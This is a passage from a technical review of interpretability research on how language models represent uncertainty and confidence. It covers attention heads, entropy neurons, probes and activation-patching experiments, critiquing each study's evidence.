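| Wrong labels | Ordinary entropy | 0.177 | 0.385 | 0.734 |
| Wrong labels | Average function vector | 0.164 | 0.316 | 0.628 |
| Wrong labels | Self-function vector | 0.167 | 0.424 | 0.798 |
| Distorted question | Ordinary entropy | 0.213 | 0.115 | 0.081 |
| Distorted question | Average function vector | 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.063 |
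| Distorted question | Self-function vector | 0.148 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

The self-function vector has the best score in eight of the nine comparisons, but often by a small margin. With two-answer examples, the average function vector does nearly as well in the two smaller models, although it contains nothing specific to the prompt under test. Most of the gain over ordinary entropy in those cases must therefore come from injecting some vector for the task. The evidence for using the prompt's own vector is stronger with wrong labels in the 70B model, where the correlation rises from 0.628 to 0.798.

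The distorted questions are a weak test of separation because they barely changed the largest model's ordinary entropy (0.081), leaving little epistemic uncertainty to separate out. They affected Qwen2.5-7B more clearly, but the correlation was 0.295 for ordinary entropy and 0.289 for the self-function vector, so the method removed almost none of that effect. The most direct check would be the correlations for Chung and colleagues' own epistemic estimate, which they do not report.

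The reason for expecting distorted questions to raise epistemic uncertainty is also unclear. Chung and colleagues drew this expectation from experiments on artificial data, in which they moved the question away from the examples and measured epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by another method. In the main text, they report that epistemic uncertainty rose in large models while aleatoric uncertainty stayed nearly fixed. In the appendix, they report the reverse but still recommend the test for epistemic uncertainty, so one of the two descriptions is probably a mistake.

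They also used the aleatoric score to detect wrong answers. For LLaMA2-7B on the WordNet questions with one right answer, the score's AUROC was 0.899, against 0.872 for ordinary entropy and 0.875 for token confidence. The gap was wider on GSM8K math problems in multiple-choice form, at 0.749 against 0.554 and 0.605. For this test they chose the layer and number of heads from 63 combinations on validation data. The score may therefore be useful for detecting errors, whether or not it measures aleatoric uncertainty.

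### One intervention in place of an average

The theory requires the average entropy over many possible tasks, weighted by their probabilities, but Chung and colleagues use the entropy after a single intervention. The same prompt always gives the same vector and result, so the method doesn't sample from the possible tasks.

This removes the guarantee that the epistemic part is non-negative. In the exact formula, the ordinary prediction is the weighted average of the predictions for each task. The entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies, so the total is at least as large as the aleatoric part. The prediction after one intervention has no such relationship to the ordinary prediction.

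Suppose task A has a probability of 0.9 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, while task B has a probability of 0.1 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.941, with an entropy of 0.323 bits. The correct aleatoric part is 0.173 bits, which leaves 0.151 for the epistemic part (the figures are rounded). If an intervention made the model carry out only task B, the estimated aleatoric part would be 1 bit and the epistemic part −0.677 bits. Setting such negative values to zero would hide them, but the estimate would still be wrong.

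Another problem is that a self-function vector probably doesn't represent a single task. If the prompt fits two tasks, the findings of Wang and colleagues suggest that its function vector blends contributions from examples of both. Adding more of the same blend won't necessarily settle which task applies. In the example with two equally likely tasks, the prediction after the intervention might still be 50:50. The method would then give 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, when the correct values are 0.469 and 0.531 bits. The later layers are not linear, so the extra signal could also push the model towards one task, but the method can't ensure that this happens in proportion to the tasks' probabilities.

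Chung and colleagues defend the single intervention by comparing it with averages over up to 50 random selections from the chosen heads. In LLaMA2-7B, the results differed by 0.042 on average with one random selection and by 0.024 with 50, while the aleatoric score averaged 1.302, so the choice among these heads makes little difference. But every selection comes from the same prompt and contains much the same mix of tasks, so averaging over selections is not averaging over tasks. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far function vectors capture the true posterior.

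The small transformers of Yan and colleagues would allow a proper test because the correct posterior is known there. One could set the residual stream to each task vector in turn, record the entropy of each prediction, and average the entropies, weighted by the posterior probabilities. If a single self-function vector gave a value close to this average on prompts that fit two tasks, that would be a good reason to trust the shortcut in larger models.

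## Heads involved in token confidence and in recognising unknown facts

A model that has identified its task can still be unsure of the answer. Suppose a model gives "Sugeno" a probability of 0.5 on the Rosenblatt question, and ablating one head lowers this to 0.3. The head may carry a signal about how reliable the answer is, or it may carry part of the fact, such as the link between the award and the name, so that confidence falls because that part is missing. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by ablating the head on many unrelated questions. Removing a general uncertainty signal should change confidence on most of them without changing which answer the model prefers. Other heads' activity may merely correlate with errors, and ablating those heads would change neither confidence nor the preferred answer.

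### A head that suppresses copying

The head with the best-documented effect on token confidence is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. It is one of the two heads that lower the logit of the right name in the sentences with John and Mary. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) found that it does much the same in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. That prediction is in the residual stream at "and", so L10H7's query there matches the key of the earlier "love". The head attends to that word and writes a vector that lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

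McDougall and colleagues checked this account against the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also tested which key best matches a query that contains the prediction of a single token. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was that token's own key.

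They then removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. If $D_{\text{keep}}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions after this change, and $D_{\text{abl}}$ the divergence after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect, then

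$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{keep}}}{D_{\text{abl}}} = 0.769$$

Copy suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's direct effect on ordinary web text, an unusually large share for an explanation of a single head.

McDougall and colleagues measured each head's effect on confidence by subtracting its direct contribution from the final logits. Most heads in GPT-2 small lower the entropy of the prediction, but L10H7 raises it. They also scored overconfidence from 0 for perfect calibration to 1 for a model that is always certain. L10H7 lowers this score, while most heads raise it. They write in their appendix that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident. This contradicts their other results and is probably a slip, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident.

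Even so, the head doesn't simply make predictions less certain. The table shows an invented example with three possible words, in which the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.

| | "love" | "war" | "peace" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" leads, before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| "Love" leads, after | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.46 |
| "War" leads, before | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
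| "War" leads, after | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 1.09 |

L10H7's suppression of a copied word raises entropy when that word is the model's top prediction and lowers it when another word is. On average the head raises entropy, presumably because it acts most strongly when the model is confidently predicting a copied word.

For similar reasons, McDougall and colleagues doubt that "calibration head" is the right name. Training penalises confident errors heavily, so such heads might form to limit overconfidence. But they might also form to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, with better calibration as a side effect. The researchers suggest checking saved versions of a model from different stages of training to see whether these heads appear together with the copying heads. On the present evidence, L10H7 responds to a particular predicted word that has already appeared, and nothing suggests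 that it represents how likely the prediction is to be right. McDougall and colleagues also found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia models.

### Neurons that rescale the logits

Both attention heads and MLP neurons affect token confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last MLP block. These neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have little direct effect on any logit. But they increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. If there are only two tokens, with logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Dividing both logits by 1.25 lowers this to 83% and leaves the order unchanged.

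This is closer to a general confidence control than anything L10H7 does, because it works regardless of which words are competing. A search limited to attention heads would miss it. If ablating a head changes confidence, the change could therefore come from the head's influence on these neurons.

### Attention to the preceding token

RAUQ, a method that Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates uncertainty from attention weights without changing the model. As Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, recount, Vazhentsev and colleagues noticed that a few heads usually attend strongly to the preceding token, but do so less when the model is about to make an error. RAUQ picks one such head in each layer, the one with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then calculates a running confidence for each generated token:

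$$c_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_{t,t-1}\, c_{t-1}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, $a_{t,t-1}$ is the head's attention to the preceding token, and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the token's probability is 0.8 and the previous confidence was 0.9, an attention weight of 0.7 gives a new confidence $c_t$ of 0.715, while a weight of 0.3 gives 0.535. RAUQ averages $-\log c_t$ over the answer in each layer and uses the largest of these averages as the uncertainty.

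Vazhentsev and colleagues select the heads they call "uncertainty-aware" without using any information about errors. Their method would pick any head that consistently attends to the previous token. Hajji and colleagues tested whether the choice of head matters by replacing the selected head's attention with the average over all heads in the layer. With all datasets combined, the average gave a slightly higher AUROC in five of six instruction-tuned models, and the difference was below 0.01 in all six. The signal is therefore probably not specific to a few heads.

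Attention seems to contain information that token probabilities don't. On passages that contradict themselves, RAUQ detected errors in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.504 for perplexity, which depends only on token probabilities. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because Hajji and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on a group of benchmarks that included this one.

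Results on other data are less favourable. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored methods by how well they rank answers for rejection, with 0 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, RAUQ scored between 0.37 and 0.48 across four models, and the plain probability of the answer did better in every one. A version of RAUQ based on entropy scored between 0.47 and 0.53. Kim and colleagues conclude that RAUQ owes its performance to the entropy rather than the attention. That may go too far, since the entropy version also beat average token entropy alone in all four models on CoQA. These results are also only correlations. If weaker attention to the preceding token were a cause of low confidence, forcing the attention weight back up should raise confidence, and RAUQ includes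 no such test.

### Answers that depend on a few heads

Kim and colleagues do intervene on heads, to look for answers that are confident but fragile. Their method, ASMI, generates an answer normally and then recalculates its token probabilities 40 times, each time setting a random selection of heads to zero in one layer about 60% of the way through the model. Each of the 32 heads in that layer has a 15% chance of removal, so a typical run loses about five. The score for token $t$ is

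$$\mathrm{MI}_t = H(\bar p_t) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(p_t^{(s)}\big)$$

where $p_t^{(s)}$ is the prediction in run $s$, $\bar p_t$ the average prediction and $S$ the number of runs. This is the same mutual information that separates uncertainty about the task from other uncertainty, with masked versions of the model in place of the tasks. It is high when the runs make confident but conflicting predictions. The main version of ASMI also reduces the score when the competing tokens have similar meanings, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

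On BabiQA, a set of questions about short artificial stories, Qwen3-4B was wrong on 31% of its confident but fragile answers, compared with 10% of its other confident answers. Some of this difference could still reflect differences in token confidence within the confident group, so Kim and colleagues removed the part of the score that token confidence and entropy could predict. The remainder detected errors on BabiQA with an AUROC of 0.589. On the other questions with passages, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.55 in the two Qwen models, and one of these values fell from 0.550 to 0.501 when Kim and colleagues drew new random masks. On TriviaQA, where the models had to answer from memory, the remainder was no better than chance.

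Kim and colleagues predicted this difference because heads carry information from a passage to the answer, while the models may store remembered facts mainly in MLP blocks. Masking heads should therefore reveal answers that rely on a weak connection to the passage. They also asked the SQuAD questions with and without the passage. ASMI scored 0.034 below the plain answer probability with the passage and 0.054 below it without the passage. Only the second gap was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that this comparison adds little support for the prediction.

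They also tested whether particular heads cause the fragility. For each dataset, they took the 200 generated tokens with the highest scores and the 200 with the lowest, and used 300 further masked runs to estimate which heads mattered most for each token. They then ablated those heads together. The table shows how often this changed the prediction for the high-scoring tokens in Qwen3-4B.

| Dataset | Where the answer comes from | 1 head | 4 heads | 8 heads |
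|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Passage | 16% | 36% | 43% |
| SQuAD | Passage | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| BabiQA | Story | 25% | 41% | 42% |
| TriviaQA | Memory | 22% | 57% | 63% |

Among the low-scoring tokens, at most 1% changed. The difference from high-scoring tokens is less informative than it looks, because a high score already means that masking heads changes the prediction, so a further ablation of the most influential heads was very likely to change it too. The least fragile tokens also had more than 99% of the probability on one candidate, so almost no small disturbance would have changed them. A stricter test would match the tokens by confidence and compare the critical heads with an equal number of random ones.

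Predictions on TriviaQA depended on heads at least as much as on the other datasets, but measuring this dependence gave no information about errors beyond what token confidence already provided. The critical heads therefore seem to carry information needed for the answer. The uncertainty score comes only from comparing 40 separate runs, and there is no evidence that any head represents it during a normal run.

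### Heads linked to abandoning a correct answer

A model may answer correctly and then back down when someone asks whether it is sure. Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads. They hid a sentence containing the answer to a question in a long unrelated text, asked the model the question, and then asked it to say "yes" or "no" to whether it was sure. They counted a "no" after a correct answer as abandoning that answer, although the model never had to give a different one.

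To find the heads involved, they ranked heads by how often each attended most strongly to the token "yes" or "no" in cases where the model wrongly replied "no". They then masked the top-ranked heads on 400 new prompts.

| Heads masked | "Yes" after a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 5 | 82.5% |
| 10 | 78.0% |
| 15 | 72.8% |
| 20 | 54.0% |

Masking just two heads that scored highly across the unwanted cases, one in layer 11 and one in layer 17, raised the figure to 72.3%. The 400 prompts used only five different hidden sentences, so these gains are less certain than the sample size suggests. The main comparison is also with no masking rather than with masking random heads. But in a separate experiment on heads that retrieve text, masking random heads made "yes" gradually less common, so the rise is unlikely to be a general effect of masking heads.

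Masking might have made the model more inclined to say "yes" regardless of the answer. Singha Roy and colleagues checked this by inserting wrong answers into the conversation and asking the same question. The model rejected all of them both with and without masking. But masking could still have shifted the model towards "yes" without changing its replies. For example, if the logit of "no" was 8 higher than that of "yes" on these answers, masking could have narrowed the gap to 6.

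Their tests on five ordinary question sets suggest that this did happen to some extent. After masking, the model also said "yes" slightly more often about its wrong answers. For correct answers, "yes" became more common on the easier sets but less common on MathQA, the hardest. On most sets, the heads therefore seem to affect how readily the model stands by its answers, right or wrong. Singha Roy and colleagues chose the heads for their attention to the words "yes" and "no", so they may also just help write the reply. The same ambiguity applies to the heads that Li and colleagues selected for weighing evidence. To show that these heads carry uncertainty, a study would need to find that masking them changes how well the replies separate right answers from wrong ones.

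### The "I know" probe and the parts that produce the answer

Token confidence differs from P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same parts of a model determine P(IK) and produce the answer. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question, and trained a probe on the last layer's output at the end of the question to predict the fraction of answers that were correct.

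They intervened on the residual stream, MLP blocks and whole attention layers, but not on individual heads. In one experiment, they zeroed the vectors of a question's subject, such as "Abdullah Ahmad Badawi" in "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", and then restored the model's internal state at one location at a time. This is activation patching, though they sometimes call it path patching. If answering and P(IK) depend on the same locations, each restoration should recover the same fraction of the probe's output as of the probability of the correct answer's first token. Across 100 questions per model, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in the restored probability in most cases. The important locations were the subject's tokens in earlier layers and the last token in later layers.

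In the second experiment, Teplica and colleagues zero-ablated one attention layer or MLP block at a time. Changes in the probe's output predicted changes in accuracy less closely here, with a median $R^2$ of 0.33. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, the match was significantly better than when they shuffled the layers. They shuffled attention layers and MLP blocks separately so that a general difference between the two could not explain the match. They also ablated random sets of about a fifth of the components and estimated each one's contribution by regression, which gave a significant match in all but one case.

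The overlap was only partial. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" made the correct answer (also "Google") less likely but raised the probe's estimate that the model knew it. Information about the answer and information used by the probe also often reached the last position in different layers. Since only attention heads move information between positions, different heads may carry the two kinds of information, though Teplica and colleagues did not test this by intervening on heads.

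They conclude that the model's confidence comes from introspection on its question-answering process. Their results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the probe mostly reads token confidence. If the subject is missing, the model can't retrieve the fact, and any measure taken from the last layer is likely to change along with the answer. The patching experiment also left out questions on which the correct token had a probability of 0.05 or less, which excludes most cases where the model is confidently wrong. In those cases, a signal about knowledge would differ most from the strength of the preferred answer.

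The probe reads the residual stream after the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so no later head or MLP block can use the information it reads there. The experiments are good evidence that the same broad parts of the model support both the answer and the probe's estimate of the model's knowledge, but they can't show that the model itself uses such an estimate.

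### Directions for known and unknown entities

An earlier study found a signal in the middle layers, where later components can still respond to it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed an entity as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For each direction they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

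$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A direction that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To avoid directions specific to one kind of entity, they scored each direction on four kinds and chose the one with the highest minimum score. They chose the direction for known names in the same way. The best directions were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the unknown-entity direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the known-entity direction was active on the real names.

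Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model by adding a direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the instruction. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every time, and it also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, instead of refusing. As a control, they added ten random directions of the same strength. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

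The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream itself, so the steered model was far outside its normal range. A removal experiment is therefore more convincing. Ferrando and colleagues changed every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction $d$, a row vector of length one:

$$W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d$$

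Refusals fell sharply. The chat model evidently uses this direction, or something that depends on it, when it declines to answer. The autoencoders came from the base model, so chat training probably built refusal partly on a signal the base model already had.

Ferrando and colleagues patched head outputs between prompts about known and unknown entities and found that early heads gather information from a name's tokens at the last one, and later heads move the entity's attributes from there to the end of the prompt. The unknown-entity direction reduces the later heads' attention to the name. The results, which they describe as an initial exploration, suggest that the direction signals that a name is unfamiliar, while the later heads carry the facts about it. Ablating those heads would lower confidence in the right answer even if they hold no uncertainty signal.

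Later work at Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports a related arrangement in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Activating the familiar-name features on an unknown name could make the model invent an answer. The analysis took the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain how heads come to attend to a name or not.

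A model can be familiar with a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. It may know LeBron James's birth year but not his third-grade teacher, and a direction that responds to his name would be equally active for both questions. Rare spellings and rare names also occur together with missing knowledge, so the three are hard to separate in this dataset. Asking about facts the model knows and facts it doesn't know for the same person would hold the name constant. If the direction and the later heads behaved the same way on both kinds of question, they would be tracking familiarity with the person rather than whether the model can answer.

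## How a model computes the confidence it states

A model asked how sure it is of an answer has to turn something in its activations into a word or a number. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested two hypotheses about when the model computes its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, it does so only when asked, by attending from the end of the prompt back to the question and answer. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, it computes a confidence signal as soon as the answer is complete, stores it in the residual stream near the answer, and retrieves it when asked.

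The layout of their prompt makes the difference testable. The prompt contains the question, the model's own earlier answer, a newline, instructions that list ten confidence classes, and finally "Confidence:". A position can't draw on later tokens, so the vector at the newline can't depend on the request for a confidence rating. If that vector influences the stated confidence, the model must have computed something relevant before the request. However, the prompt opens by announcing a question and an earlier answer, which might be enough to lead the model to evaluate the answer. The experiments don't show whether the model would do so without that cue.

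A model's stated confidence could be a readout of the answer's token probabilities, or it could come from a further evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on trivia questions. The model answered 77.4% of them correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12. Each of the ten confidence classes begins with a different token, so a single forward pass shows which class is most probable. Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the whole residual-stream vector at one position, or on the attention between positions, but never on a single head.

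### Interventions at the newline

To build a steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately over 25 trials rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", then took the difference. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to 3% of the residual stream's usual length and added it at two or five times that length. Ferrando and colleagues steered far more strongly, with vectors about twice as long as the residual stream.

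Steering at the newline raised or lowered the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25, and steering at the final colon did so most in layers 30 to 35. This order is consistent with a signal that forms at the newline and reaches the end of the prompt in later layers.

One control position was the token right after the newline, where the instructions begin. The answer is just as accessible from there, but steering had no effect, so disturbing an arbitrary token near the answer is not enough to change the rating. Another control was the colon after the first "Confidence" in the instructions. It is the same token as the final colon, but the model doesn't produce its rating there, and steering it had no effect either.

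Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions kept activations within natural variation, but their figures only partly support this. At the newline in layer 25, the middle 90% of cosine similarities between natural pairs of trials run from 0.998 to 1.000. The weaker steering left a similarity of 0.999 to the original vector, while the stronger steering reduced it to between 0.992 and 0.994. The stronger steering disturbed the control token about as much without changing the rating, so unusual activations can't fully explain the effect at the newline, but the weaker steering is still the safer evidence.

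Patching tests whether the newline's vector is enough to restore confidence. In 200 high-confidence trials, the researchers replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages from other trials, which lowered the stated confidence to the bottom class. They then copied in the original vector at one position and layer. To test whether the model needs the vector, they used mean ablation, replacing the vector with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials.

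| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Next token (control) | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest in layers 21–25 | No effect | Strongest in layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Restores 24.3% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | −1.4% | Nearly full recovery in late layers |
| Mean ablation | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | No effect | Partial disruption after layer 30 |
| Swap between trials | Moves confidence towards the donor's, peak at layer 26 | No effect | Same effect in later layers |

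Recovery at the final colon is unsurprising because the last vector there determines the output directly. The 24.3% recovery at the newline is more informative but has two possible explanations. Replacing the answer with averaged embeddings leaves the prompt without a sensible answer, so the restored vector might carry the model's degree of confidence or just the information that a real answer came before.

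### Swapping activations between trials

A vector from another trial carries information about a different question, which could itself disturb the rating. To separate this effect from that of confidence, Kumaran and colleagues used a two-by-two design, placing newline vectors from high- and low-confidence donor trials into both high- and low-confidence recipient trials.

As an invented example, suppose the model states a confidence of 0.85 on the recipient trial. Replacing that trial's newline vector with one from another high-confidence trial lowers the stated confidence to 0.80, while using one from a low-confidence trial lowers it to 0.60. Both replacements introduce content from a different trial, so the drop of 0.05 estimates the general effect of doing so. The additional drop of 0.20 must come from something that differs between high-confidence and low-confidence donor trials.

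In the experiment, donors with a different confidence level from the recipient moved the rating towards their own level in both directions, and by more than donors with the same level did. The same 400 high-confidence recipients received both kinds of donor, and the donors resembled the recipients in question and answer length. The low-confidence side is less certain because it had only 221 distinct trials, which the researchers sampled repeatedly to reach 400.

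The experiment doesn't establish Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the newline does more than encode content that correlates with confidence. Its design averages out what is particular to each question, but not what high-confidence questions have in common. If most of them involve famous people, the donor vector could transfer a signal for "familiar name", which the model could turn into a high rating when asked. A stricter swap would use two answers to the same question, one that the model rates highly and one that it doesn't, so that the question's subject is the same in donor and recipient.

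This gap also affects the choice between the two hypotheses, because an intermediate one is possible. The newline might store evidence, such as how familiar the names are, that later layers convert into confidence only when the model is asked for it. One could test this by steering along the "confidence" direction at the newline and then asking for a different judgement, such as how famous the person in the answer is. If that rating also changed, the stored signal would be broader than confidence.

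### The content of the stored signal

To compare the newline's activations with token probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues fitted regressions that predict the stated confidence. They summarised the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last token. They then calculated how much the newline's activations add:

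$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-probabilities}}$$

The six summaries together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, and adding the activations at the newline in layer 40 explained a further 38.0%. The second figure may be an underestimate, because a separate regression with a tuned penalty explained roughly 75% from the newline's activations alone.

The probe worked best at layer 40, but interventions at the newline had their largest effects in layers 21 to 26. Some of what the probe decodes at layer 40 may therefore have little effect on the rating. Probes also decoded the stated confidence at both control positions, where steering had no effect.

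Kumaran and colleagues also tested the colon just before the answer, where the final vector gives the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and mean ablation at this position left the stated confidence unchanged, and a probe there explained only about 20% of the variance in that confidence. They take this as evidence that the model evaluates its answer separately from generating it. But a head in layer 25 can read only what earlier positions contain by that layer, long before the final token probabilities exist, so the newline could not have copied them in any case. The result also doesn't rule out that the model re-estimates something similar from the answer's tokens.

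Stated confidence was a slightly worse guide to correctness than the answer's mean log-probability, even though it contains more information. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability. Kim and Kang report that earlier comparisons of the two kinds of confidence reached opposite conclusions. Token confidence depends heavily on the prompt, so computing the log-probabilities under a different prompt could also change the 10.0%.

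A follow-up experiment suggests that the stored signal may also contain information about whether the model will commit to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had Gemma 4 31B answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions and decide in a later run whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Probes trained on the residual stream just after the answer, before any mention of this choice, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but the answer's correctness with only 0.66. At the last token of the question, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appears only after the model answers. Gemma 3 27B showed a similar pattern.

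Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to stand by an answer more than its estimate of whether the answer is correct. The gap between the two probes is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because even an ideal estimate of correctness could predict the model's later decision better than it predicts the truth. The decision is the model's own output and depends on similar activations, while correctness also depends on facts the model may lack. Still, the result makes it hard to describe the stored signal simply as an accurate evaluation of answer quality.

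### Following the signal by blocking attention

Steering and swaps show that the newline's vector can affect the rating, but not how the information travels. To trace its route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions. Their clearest test used a much shorter prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 9 almost immediately after the newline. They blocked all heads across windows of 12 consecutive layers and counted how often the stated number changed over 500 trials.

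Blocking the final token's attention to the newline changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases, with the strongest effect in windows centred on layers 30 to 36. Blocking its attention to the control token after the newline changed about 10%, which is the baseline for removing an unimportant connection. Blocking its attention to the whole question and answer also changed only about 10%. The final token evidently takes information from the newline and does not need to attend to the answer directly.

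Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20% of the outputs, and the effect peaked earlier, around layers 22 to 28. The information therefore seems to move from the answer to the newline and then to the end of the prompt.

With the original prompt, blocking the final colon's attention to the newline had no effect beyond the control. That prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the two positions. Any of them can read the newline and pass the information on, so removing the direct connection isn't enough to stop it. Broader blocks support this explanation:

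| Attention blocked in the longer prompt | Outputs changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | About 10% |
| All later tokens to the newline | 20% |
| All later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read it | 20% |
| All later tokens to every answer token | 70% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read them | 40% |

Letting only the newline attend to the answer prevents a large share of the changes, which is good evidence that the newline relays information about the answer. But in the last row, 40% of the outputs still change even though the newline can attend to the entire answer, so the instruction tokens must also get some information directly from the answer.

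These experiments rule out one version of just-in-time computation, in which the final token itself reads the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues say they rule out just-in-time computation in general, but the model could still compute part of its confidence at the instruction tokens, which come after the newline, once the prompt has mentioned confidence. Even with the short prompt, about 79% of the numbers stayed the same when the final token couldn't attend to the newline in the blocked layers. The signal may have passed through the few tokens in between or through layers that weren't blocked. Cached retrieval is probably one important route among several, and Kumaran and colleagues call it the dominant pathway rather than the only one.

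Each block covers every head in 12 layers, so the experiment can't show whether one head or dozens retrieve the signal. Kumaran and colleagues leave the search for individual heads to future work.

### Other prompts and reasoning models

The newline also mattered with a numeric scale from 0 to 100, with math and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect in that model. The results were more mixed in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swaps at the newline changed its stated confidence, but mean ablation had no more effect at the newline than at the control position. The newline's vector could therefore shift the rating but wasn't necessary for producing it.

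Probing showed that information about the later rating increased over the course of the written reasoning, and that a probe could read the rating about as well at the last token of the reasoning as at the newline. The model may be able to do without the newline because the reasoning contains enough information to produce the rating.

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) gave the reasoning text of DeepSeek R1-32B to a separate model, which could reconstruct very similar confidence ratings without access to R1's activations. A reasoning model's stated confidence may therefore depend largely on visible signs in the text, such as hesitation or a change of approach. One could test how much the stored activations add by keeping the reasoning text fixed and swapping only the vectors at its tokens.

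### A circuit for overconfidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that make stated confidence too high, whereas Kumaran and colleagues worked with positions. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (36 layers of 16 heads) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers of 24 heads). Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

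A rating can be any of a hundred numbers, so there is no single pair of tokens to compare. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare a set $\mathcal{H}$ of six high ratings, from 70 to 99, with a set $\mathcal{L}$ of six low ratings, from 0 to 30. Their target-set logit difference (TSLD) is

$$\mathrm{TSLD}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z_{c_1}(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z_{c_1}(x)$$

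where $z_{c_1}(x)$ is the logit of the first token of the number $c$ at the end of the prompt. A high TSLD means that the model favors high ratings. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 70 and 75 share their first token, so the measure is coarse. But changes in TSLD correlated with changes in the actual ratings at 0.815 in Qwen and 0.734 in Llama.

The clean prompt contains a wrong answer that the model gave, and the corrupted prompt replaces it with the right one. When asked "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", for example, the model had answered "architect", so the corrupted prompt contains "politician" instead. Zhao and colleagues kept the cases in which this replacement sharply lowered the TSLD, which means the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one.

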